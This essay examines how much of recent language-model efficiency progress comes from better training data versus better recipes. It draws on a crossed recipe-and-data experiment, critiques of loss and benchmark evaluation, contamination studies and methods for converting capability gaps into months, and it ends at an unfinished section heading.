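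*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the evidence for scale dependence as conclusive and models an extreme form of it, in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is already larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until compute increases. The numbers are too uncertain to be conclusive. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the reconstruction extrapolates the curves to roughly a hundred thousand times more compute. Earlier studies also disagree about whether changing the architecture alters the exponent.

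### What the remainder can't tell us

Dividing Ho and colleagues' 22,000 by the 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed leaves a factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues list data selection as one possible explanation for this remainder, along with better tokenizers, errors in the exponents and many small innovations they did not test. They did not compare any data sets experimentally, so the remainder does not measure how much better data contributed. One of them made the same point in an online discussion of the essay *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, replying to readers who had taken the remainder as evidence about data.

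Errors in either estimate also carry over to the remainder. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the reconstructed total would range from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The remainder could then be as high as 45 or less than 1. An earlier version of the study, which Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference, had a total of 6,930, which left a remainder of only about 3.

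Even an exact remainder would probably miss much of what data contributed, because Ho and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text. A data set with more explanations and worked problems could make a model much better at answering questions while only slightly lowering its loss on those texts.

### Crossing recipes with data sets

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in *The sample efficiency black hole* that data is "the real driver of progress". In September 2026, Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that tests this claim for pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public model recipe and one public data set, then trained new models using different combinations of the two. Some models had a 2019 recipe and 2025 data, and others the reverse.

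The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, one of Ai2's open models, and differ in the optimizer, the encoding of word order and the way training begins, among other things. The data sets range from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer and read passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so differences in tokenizer or maximum passage length could not affect the comparison.

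Patel and Han trained at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from its own data set. They also tuned the learning rate, which can determine whether a recipe looks good or bad. For most recipes they tested learning rates at five combinations of model size and data, then fitted a formula to predict the best rate for other combinations. For OLMo 2 they used the values Ai2 had published.

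Patel and Han compared the finished models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Comparing them on loss would have been unfair, since a model tends to do best on text that resembles its own training data. To get the compute multiplier for a new data set, they divided the budget at which the old data set gave some score by the smallest budget at which the new one matched that score.

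| | Data | Recipe | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly multiplier | 1.51 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| Range (one standard deviation) | 1.45 to 1.57 | 1.19 to 1.29 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Multiplier from 2019 to 2025 | 12.0 | 3.7 | about 15 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. Multipliers combine by multiplication, so the natural way to divide the credit is on a logarithmic scale:

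ln 12.0 ÷ (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7) = 2.485 ÷ 3.793 ≈ 0.655

By this calculation, data accounts for about 66 percent of the gain, or 3.6 doublings of efficiency, compared with 1.9 from recipes.

Progress was uneven from year to year. The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because its patents, legal opinions and scientific papers help little with simple questions in everyday English. The recipe for GPT-NeoX, a 2022 open model, scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, although it predicted educational web text better. Patel and Han suspect noise in the tests. They say that their results depend on which recipe and data set represent each year, and that the true uncertainty about recipes is larger than their reported ranges because they could tune only a few settings.

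The experiment is much better evidence about data than the remainder in Gundlach and colleagues' study, because Patel and Han changed the data and recipes directly. But their largest run used only about a hundredth of GPT-2's training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, has enough text for that without repetition. The factor of 12 therefore mostly reflects the quality of the text and leaves out the benefit of training on trillions more tokens.

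### Do the gains multiply?

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. They trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of data and recipe at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They then predicted each model's OLMES score by adding an effect for its recipe to an effect for its data. This explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, leaving 12 percent for interactions and noise.

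If the gains in compute were also independent, they would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But the measured rate for both together is 1.57 times a year, which over six years is 1.57⁶, or about 15. The reported uncertainty doesn't cover the difference, because the six-year range for both together is 11 to 20, while the lower ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26.

Both results can be true, because one is about test scores and the other is about compute. The regression fits all 49 combinations, most of which pair recipes and data from different years, whereas the joint multiplier compares only the oldest pair with the newest. Scores also may not rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. The model with both improvements matches the 2019 score at a much smaller budget, where each improvement may be worth less. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar shortfall among changes to the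 model alone.

The shortfall makes data's share less exact than 66 percent suggests. If the total really was 15 and each separate multiplier describes an improvement to the 2019 starting point, the split depends on which change is counted first. Counting better data first gives a factor of 12 for data and only 1.25 for recipes. Counting recipes first gives 3.7 for recipes and about 4 for data. On a logarithmic scale, data's share is 92 percent in the first case and 52 percent in the second, averaging 72 percent. Data accounts for more than half of the improvement either way, at least on these tests and at this scale.

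### Why the yearly rate is so low

Patel and Han's gain of 1.57 times a year is far below the roughly 3 times a year that researchers usually take from Ho and colleagues. Over six years, the two rates compound to 15 times and 729 times. Anson Ho has since recalculated the uncertainty with updated data. His essay for Epoch AI gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, which just includes Patel and Han's rate.

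Patel and Han give several reasons for the difference. Some improvements, such as changes that keep the signals inside a big network from growing out of control, help only in larger models or on longer passages. Others make a model cheaper to run without reducing the compute needed to train it. The experiment also leaves out better tokenizers, synthetic text, newly collected sources and material written by paid experts. A multiplier measured on ten easy tests can also differ a lot from one measured on loss or on harder tests such as programming.

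Patel and Han's experiment could not capture the two largest gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. One was the switch to Transformers, which came before 2019. The other was Hoffmann and colleagues' correction, which made no difference here because Patel and Han gave every combination its own best model size, including those with recipes from before the correction. So the factor of 3.7 measures refinements to the Transformer and leaves out much of what model research achieved.

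### Is "algorithmic" progress mostly data progress?

Researchers often use "algorithmic progress" to mean all the improvement that compute doesn't explain. AI researcher Beren Millidge objects to the term in *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the essay behind the online discussion. Millidge thinks that forecasters should count compute, algorithms and data separately, and that much of the improvement they now credit to algorithms came from data.

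Millidge argues from experience that few algorithmic changes in recent years had a massive effect, apart from reinforcement learning and mid-training, which themselves depend on suitable data. The Chinese model Qwen 3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference to Qwen 3's data, which is more plentiful and closer to the skills that benchmarks test. Laboratories also spend heavily on data. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each have yearly revenue of about $1 billion.

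None of this isolates the effect of pretraining data. Training on more text also takes more compute, so Qwen 3 had an advantage over Llama 2 in both data and compute. Much of the spending on human-made data goes to practice tasks and example answers for post-training. Millidge acknowledged that the argument lacked detailed evidence. He proposed testing old and new recipes on old and new data at fixed compute, much as Patel and Han later did, and expected data to account for most of the gain. Their result supports that prediction for small models.

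Patel and Han nevertheless argue that model research mattered, mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and chips can spend too much time waiting for one another. An innovation that solves one of these problems might have a compute multiplier of 1 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and still be essential for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues similarly point out that some of the changes they ablated barely improved efficiency but made training much more reliable.

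This work is easy to overlook in figures for chip utilization. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, lists 30 percent on a single chip in 2019, 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips in 2024, and 39 percent for Llama 4 on 32,000 chips in 2025. Utilization hardly changed, but larger clusters lose more time to communication, so keeping it level across thousands of chips took constant engineering. Most accounts count the benefit as growth in compute.

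The same reply objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of others. One of these, the Muon optimizer, may be worth a factor of about 2. A coauthor answered that the study covers only the period up to mid-2023. The objection therefore doesn't undermine their account of that period, but suggests that recipes have contributed more since then.

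Comparisons between published models can't show how much of the improvement came from data. The reply points out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. Gopher's developers described no method that would obviously explain this. Byrnes suggested that data could be the reason, because Gopher's training data included 2.1 terabytes of books, while Pythia and Cerebras-GPT were trained on The Pile, which has about 0.1 terabytes. Unpublished methods or better tuning would explain the result equally well.

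Byrnes also tried to divide up a more recent gain. The small open model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, and training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this factor of 600 is the product of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the hardware better and 8 from data. If the hardware and software factors are left out, data accounts for 56 percent of the rest on a logarithmic scale. This is more a plausibility check than independent evidence, since Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total.

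### Would the split be the same for frontier models?

Data could well account for a smaller share of the improvement at the frontier. The data sets in Patel and Han's experiment improved largely through stricter selection, which helps small models most. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, the larger the model, the sooner unfiltered web text overtook the filtered versions. Patel and Han's models were small and had enough data to avoid repetition, and both conditions favor filtering.

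The contribution of recipes might also grow with scale, especially if the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs increases with compute, as Forethought suggests. OLMo 2, Patel and Han's recipe for 2025, is not a mixture-of-experts model. The effect is probably smaller among ordinary Transformers. If the exponents for the retro and modern versions held, the modern version's advantage would grow by about 11 percent with each tenfold increase in compute and would slightly more than double over a hundred-million-fold increase.

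Other kinds of data improvement could shift the split back toward data. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho now estimates that efficiency across all of training improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain, which Ho finds hard to explain by the differences between their architectures. He thinks better data, including synthetic text, accounts for most of it, though he is not convinced the numbers add up even with scale-dependent gains included. One reason to favor data is that models have recently improved a great deal without much growth in training compute, and scale-dependent gains require that growth.

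Synthetic text also makes it harder to separate the effect of data from that of compute. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. That is a gain of more than thirty times from better data only if the comparison excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

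## Why standard tests can misjudge gains from data

Patel and Han's factor of 12 for better data came from small models and ten short tests. Other tests or larger models could have given a very different number. Some features of standard tests hide real gains from data, and others overstate the gains from data that mainly prepares a model for the test.

### Loss rewards resemblance

A model's loss on a fixed text depends on how closely its training data resembles that text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, consider an ideal model that has learned its training data perfectly. Its loss on a test text has two parts:

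loss = H(test) + KL(test ‖ training)

H is the entropy of the test text, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from the mismatch between the test text and the training data. Making the training mix less like the test text raises KL, even if the change makes the model more useful.

Nait Saada and colleagues saw this happen with quality filters. They trained models of 350 million parameters on web pages chosen by a classifier that used a trusted collection as its example of good text. As the filter got stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, generally rose. For most of the trusted collections they tried, however, loss on that collection first fell and then rose again. For two of them, a strict filter gave a higher loss than no filter. The classifier ranks a page by how much more likely it is in the trusted collection than on the ordinary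 web, so it ranks pages unlike the ordinary web above pages typical of the collection. Judging by loss alone would have meant rejecting filters that raised the test score.

The effect on an estimate of efficiency can be large. Suppose a developer replaces a fifth of Chinchilla's training text with mathematics that doesn't help the model predict prose. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the loss on prose would rise by only about 0.01, but training with a quarter less compute would raise it by the same amount. On a test of prose, the new data would therefore appear to make the model worse, however much it improved the model's mathematics.

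Loss can also make data look better than it is, since adding code to the mix lowers the loss on test code such as OpenAI's. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a model trained on web pages selected for their resemblance to text from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The model averaged 52.3 on ten standard tests, compared with 56.0 for a model trained on unfiltered pages. It would presumably have predicted code better, but it was worse at answering general questions.

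Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model and compared all 1,225 pairs. The variant with the lower perplexity on The Pile did better after fine-tuning in only 33 to 38 percent of pairs, which is worse than chance. However, many of the variants were trained to fill in missing passages, either in addition to or instead of predicting the next token. Such training can raise ordinary perplexity and still help with fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data.

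### What short tests leave out

Patel and Han avoided these problems by comparing models on *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which uses ten multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and factual knowledge. The broadest, MMLU, covers 57 subjects. None of them requires a model to write a program, work through a long mathematics problem or follow a long document. Gu and colleagues explain that such tasks give less useful signals for small models, so multiple-choice questions were a sensible choice for Patel and Han, but some improvements in data can hardly show up on them.

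The Pile's poor score in Patel and Han's experiment is probably an example, because its patents, legal opinions and scientific papers help little with short everyday questions. The GitHub experiment supports this explanation, and selecting pages that resembled arXiv papers gave a similarly low score of 52.6. Six of the ten tests in those experiments are also in OLMES. Patel and Han had to extrapolate to get a multiplier for The Pile, and they expect The Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it has so much more text.

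This explains the low score, but it doesn't show that The Pile had hidden strengths. Someone would have to test the same models on code and scientific text to show that.

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) give a better idea of how much short tests can miss. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. One model had only general text, which already included mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the mix was reasoning data, which consisted of questions with worked answers, mostly in mathematics, code and science.

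| Reasoning data in pretraining | Mathematics | Science | Code | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 47.1 | 40.9 | 75.6 | 52.7 |
| Small, high-quality set | 52.6 | 46.9 | 44.3 | 76.1 | 55.0 |
| Large, varied set | 75.6 | 54.4 | 49.9 | 76.5 | 64.1 |
| Both sets | 72.4 | 54.5 | 52.6 | 76.8 | 64.1 |

With both sets, the mathematics score rose by 25 points and the common-sense score by just 1.2. Three of the four common-sense tests are also in OLMES, and on those tests alone the new data would have seemed to help very little. OLMES also includes MMLU, which is in the science group here and would have shown some of the gain.

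Even for ordinary filtering, the measured gain depends on the choice of tests. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the same method of selecting web pages had a compute multiplier of 10.4 on ARC-Easy, 5.2 on MMLU and 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. A single multiplier for "better data" is an average over the tests the researchers chose.

### Small runs don't run out of text

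Even Patel and Han's largest compute-optimal run, at about 5.8 billion tokens, would use less than two thirds of OpenWebText. Production models typically train on more than 15 trillion tokens, enough to repeat OpenWebText over 1,600 times.

OpenWebText would have run short soon after the point where the experiment stopped. A compute-optimal run uses the whole dataset once at about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and five times at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is less than GPT-2's training compute. Chai and Xiong found that by that point, repeated tokens are worth about half as much as fresh ones.

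A compute multiplier stops being meaningful in much larger runs. Suppose, generously, that repetition could make OpenWebText as useful as 90 billion fresh tokens, ten times its size. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula would then put the penalty for finite data at about 0.35, and the loss could never fall below 2.04, however large the model. The same formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. If it holds, no amount of compute could match Gopher using OpenWebText, and the multiplier for switching to a larger data set would be infinite.

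The newest data set isn't always better for larger runs, though. A run of 15 trillion tokens would repeat the English part of Ultra-FineWeb, the data set chosen for 2025, about 15 times, while FineWeb has enough text for a single pass. A strictly filtered data set that gives better results than a larger one at 10¹⁹ FLOP could therefore give worse results at frontier scale.

### New sources

Most of the data sets that Patel and Han compared are different selections from Common Crawl, but developers have also found text elsewhere. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that software has so much data because programmers publish the history of their work as well as the finished code. It counts more than 1 billion commits, or recorded changes, and 500 million merged pull requests a year in public repositories. A pull request is a proposed change, often with a discussion of what is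 wrong with it. In mathematics, the developers of Qwen accumulated up to 1 trillion tokens, including synthetic text, which is about as much as all the English text in Ultra-FineWeb.

Experiments on filtered web pages can't measure what these sources add, or what a developer gains by paying experts to write new material. Akter and colleagues' results suggest the gain could be large, since their reasoning data raised the average by 11 points over a baseline that already had good web text. But such a comparison should also count the compute used to make the data. Stronger models wrote the long worked answers in the small, high-quality set, and the training budget of the 8-billion-parameter models does not include the compute this took.

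### Gains that appear only after post-training

Most experiments on pretraining data test only the base model. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) argues that some pretraining data gives a model latent abilities that only post-training activates. If so, tests of base models will miss part of the benefit of that data.

Akter and colleagues tested this by giving their models identical fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on the large, varied set had tied at 64.1 with the model trained on both that set and the high-quality examples. After fine-tuning, the first model scored 46.7 on a harder group of tests and the second scored 51.0, so the high-quality examples that had seemed to add nothing were worth more than 4 points.

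However, one of the two models had already seen the small, high-quality fine-tuning set during pretraining. A simpler possible explanation is that this model did better because it had more practice on those examples, not because pretraining had given it a latent general ability. Fine-tuning both models on new examples of similar quality would help settle the question.

The gap between the model pretrained without reasoning data and the one pretrained with both sets is harder to dismiss. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the first averaged 37.9 and the second 56.7. Doubling the fine-tuning data raised the first model's score by 7.4 points, but it still scored below the weakest of the other three. Pretraining on reasoning data evidently produced gains that more fine-tuning could not easily replace.

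Even so, the gap may overstate the benefit of better pretraining data. The model without reasoning data averaged 47.1 across MMLU and a harder version of it before post-training, but only 38.9 afterward. Test conditions differed between the two stages, but post-training may have damaged that model and so widened the gap.

### Filters that suit small models and standard tests

Other features of standard experiments exaggerate the gains from data. Mohri and colleagues found that small models benefit most from strict filtering, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* gives a formula for how the best filter changes with compute:

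F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ · C^0.25

F is the percentage of text to keep and C is training compute in FLOP. The formula gives about 2 percent at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 22 percent at 10²³. It would reach 100 percent, or no filtering, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice GPT-4's compute. That is not a reliable forecast, because the experiments stopped far short of that scale and the paper notes that a different curve might fit better at extreme scales. The advantage of filtering shrank within the tested range. For models with 7 billion parameters, the paper's method beat unfiltered text by 6.3 points after 140 billion tokens and by 3.2 points after 1.4 trillion, though part of that drop may be because higher scores leave less room to improve.

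Filters can also select text that resembles the test. Nait Saada and colleagues found that common classifiers select pages close to standard benchmarks in subject and style. They also tested whether the classifiers measure quality more broadly, reasoning that training on cleaner text should help a model predict messier text too. This held when they deliberately made text messier, but not when they used the classifiers' rankings. They conclude that the classifiers measure something closer to style or subject than to general quality.

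*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tests the effect of deliberately seeking this resemblance by selecting web pages similar to the practice questions of ten benchmarks. The table gives average scores for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Training data | The ten targeted tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pages similar to the ten tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
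| Pages similar to the other 39 tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The first data set has a compute multiplier of 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline on the ten targeted tests but is worse on the other 39. Leaked questions don't explain its advantage on the targeted tests, since removing overlapping text from the training data lowered the score by only 0.2 points in a smaller run.

Makers of ordinary data sets can also end up favoring text that resembles the tests, without intending to, because they try several filters, test the resulting models and keep the filter with the best scores. But choosing text with many different tasks in mind also seems to produce a real, if smaller, general improvement. Training on pages similar to the other 39 tests gave a higher score on the ten than training on unfiltered text, which scored 63.3.

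### Training on the test task

A developer can prepare a model for a type of test without showing it the questions, for example by adding question-and-answer text to the pretraining data or choosing the data mix based on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but think it makes comparisons between models unfair.

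Their study, which they presented at the ICLR machine learning conference, covers 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They modeled accuracy A as

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point where models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

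The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, so the newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The question format explains much of the difference. A researcher can list the possible answers as A, B, C and D and ask for a letter, or leave out the list and compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer. The table shows the newer models' advantage in percentage points.

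| Test | Answers scored separately | Answers listed as options | Options listed, after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Newer models seem to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. The questions are the same in each column, so if the models had only memorized the answers, they should have done better in both formats.

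This also affects how we should judge The Pile. The Pythia models, which were trained on it, did no better than guessing on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining data included instructions, did well. After equal tuning, the two families followed much the same trend, so Pythia's low scores were a poor measure of what it could do once tuned.

Pretraining can improve even when newer models score the same as older ones after tuning, because many of the newer models were overtrained. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, closely matches Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens with similar compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one. Closing that gap would take about twice the compute, so better data or a better recipe probably helped about as much as doubling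 the compute.

Tuning on an easy test can also make a real difference look small. After Akter and colleagues' post-training, the models pretrained with and without reasoning data scored 93 and 84 percent on GSM8K, but 45 and 12 percent on the much harder AIME 2024 competition.

Skill at answering questions with lettered options probably explains little of Patel and Han's result. OLMES tests models both with lettered options and by scoring each answer separately, then keeps the better score, and small models usually do better with separate scoring. A more serious concern for Patel and Han's factor of 12 is that the filtered text resembles the subject matter of the tests.

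### Leaked questions

Contamination occurs when test questions get into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four recent Chinese base models on 20 tests. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers. In one case it reproduced a typo from the original.

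Counting only complete matches, the researchers recovered 96 percent of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85 percent of OpenBookQA, a science test. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9 percent and zero. When they marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE fell from first place to last, and its average over the 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

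The adjusted score probably exaggerates how much ERNIE gained from the leak, because the model might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. On GSM8K, 80.1 percent of the questions had leaked, so the highest possible adjusted score was 19.9. ERNIE scored 17.2, so it answered about 86 percent of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 91 percent of the whole test. Either most of the remaining questions had also leaked undetected, or ERNIE is good at such problems, so it is unclear how much the known leak raised its score.

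Reworded test questions are harder to find than exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a 1 percent sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all its post-training data for text that teaches the solution to a test question in different words. They found such text for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76 percent of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No standard method for removing leaked questions caught more than 6.5 percent of this text.

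They also fine-tuned models on data in which 4 examples in 10,000 were reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. Scores on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. In their larger set of experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related tests. The rate of 4 in 10,000 is their estimate of how often reworded test questions occur naturally. That estimate must come from other tests, because they found no reworded MuSR questions in Olmo 3's data. The effect could also be weaker in pretraining, where the examples would be spread among trillions of other tokens.

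It can also be hard to tell contamination from useful data. In one case, the training text that matched an MBPP problem was a function that flattens a nested list, which a programming model ought to learn. Text like this raises the test score partly because it teaches the skill the test is meant to measure.

Quality filters can make benchmark contamination worse. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French models, hid 35 benchmark documents in a large collection of web text and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. The classifiers that produce more efficient training data generally ranked the benchmark documents higher. If a filter keeps a tenth of the text, including a leaked question, that question becomes ten times as common in the training data.

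Contamination doesn't seem to explain most of the gain from filters. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a filter that beat random selection by 4.13 points on a group of short tests. Leaving overlapping questions out of the scoring barely changed this lead. Removing the overlapping text from the training data reduced it to 3.40 points, about four fifths of the original gain. The check for overlap matched sequences of words, so it would have missed most reworded questions.

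### A fairer test

A better experiment would keep Patel and Han's design, which pairs every recipe with every data set, but use larger runs. At 10²² FLOP, a compute-optimal model trains on about 180 billion tokens, or 20 passes over OpenWebText. The results would include the benefit of having more text and would show whether the advantage of strict filtering shrinks. Each of the largest runs would take a thousand times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest, so researchers could probably run only a few combinations at that size.

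The tests should cover code, mathematics, science and long problems, with a separate multiplier for each. At least some should be tests that nobody used to develop the data. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues set aside four tasks that they did not look at during development. Questions written after the data sets came out would be safer still. Researchers could also measure loss in bits per byte on several kinds of new text, which would show whether a model that improved on one kind got worse on another.

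Every model should get the same preparation before testing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' method needs a suitable set of practice questions for each task, which may not exist. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only one example from the test, followed by reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. This made the rankings of models on two mathematics tests much more similar, which is encouraging, but both rankings could still be wrong.

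Some of the models should also go through full post-training on examples that are in none of the pretraining data sets, which would avoid the overlap in Akter and colleagues' experiment. For synthetic data, the compute budget should include the compute used to generate the text.

The evidence that ordinary benchmark scores overstate gains from data is stronger than the evidence that they understate them. Researchers have measured the overstatement directly, in large comparisons where an apparent advantage disappeared after equal preparation or reversed on other tests. The evidence for hidden gains after post-training comes mainly from one experiment with a serious confound. But small experiments certainly leave out the value of having more text, since nobody could train a modern frontier model on OpenWebText alone. Patel and Han's factor of 12 is therefore probably too high an estimate of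 what better filtering does for a frontier model, and probably too low an estimate of everything developers have gained from data since 2019, including new sources and greater quantity.

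## How a difference between models becomes a gap in months

An analyst needs a record of how fast models have improved to convert a difference in test score or loss into the number of months one developer is behind another. The three usual methods of conversion can give results that differ by months or even years for the same pair of models.

### Three calculations

The most direct method is to match dates. The analyst takes the follower's score and finds when the leader first reached it:

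lag = follower's date − date when the leader first reached the follower's score

Matching does not assume a pace of progress, but it requires a dated series of the leader's models. The estimated gap in months can jump when the follower's score is close to that of one of those models.

Dividing by a trend needs only the two current scores and r, the leader's rate of improvement:

lag = (leader's score − follower's score) ÷ r

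If the leader is 6 points ahead and has been gaining 12 points a year, the lag is six months. For loss, where lower is better, the gap is the follower's figure minus the leader's. This method works even if the leader never released a model near the follower's level, but it assumes steady progress across the gap.

Converting compute starts from the ratio between the two developers' effective compute:

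lag = ln(leader's effective compute ÷ follower's effective compute) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. The formula uses logarithms because effective compute multiplies by g each year. If compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold gap corresponds to one year and a twofold gap to about 3.6 months.

The same formula can convert a difference in methods alone into months. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, Microsoft says that pretraining its newest base model was 4 to 12 times as compute-efficient as pretraining the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese competitor. If efficiency triples every year, that puts DeepSeek's methods 15 to 27 months behind. At the rate of 1.57 times a year that Patel and Han measured for public data and recipes, the lag is three to five and a half years. Both estimates cover only efficiency, and a developer can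 make up for weaker methods with more chips.

All three calculations estimate how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. How long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level depends on the follower's own pace.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Matching and dividing both need scores on a common scale, but developers test their models on different benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being useful once most models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to solve this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model one number for its capability, K, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is

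score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(K − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 2, a hard test has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 2. A model with a capability of 2.5 would score 73 percent on the easy test and 27 percent on the hard one. So a model that took only the easy test and scored 73 percent has the same capability as a model that took only the hard test and scored 27 percent.

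Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, but when models have taken the same two tests, their scores show how much harder one test is than the other. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, minimizing the squared errors in the predicted scores with a mild penalty on extreme values. The paper's fit covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they add little information about how the benchmarks compare.

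The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. For example, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would change no prediction. The paper fixes both by giving WinoGrande, the common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses a more readable scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper's units, those models are at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit is about 24 ECI points.

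The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute. The researchers found afterwards that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year (range 11 to 16). They then divided the differences between models by this rate to convert them into time. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress, so Ho and colleagues concluded that several leading companies were probably a few months apart.

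A single capability score can't fully describe a model. In the same data, Claude models did better than their score predicts on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The scores that Epoch AI collected from other organizations also come from different test set-ups. Very hard new benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have scored well on them yet.

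### How eight points can be four months or eight

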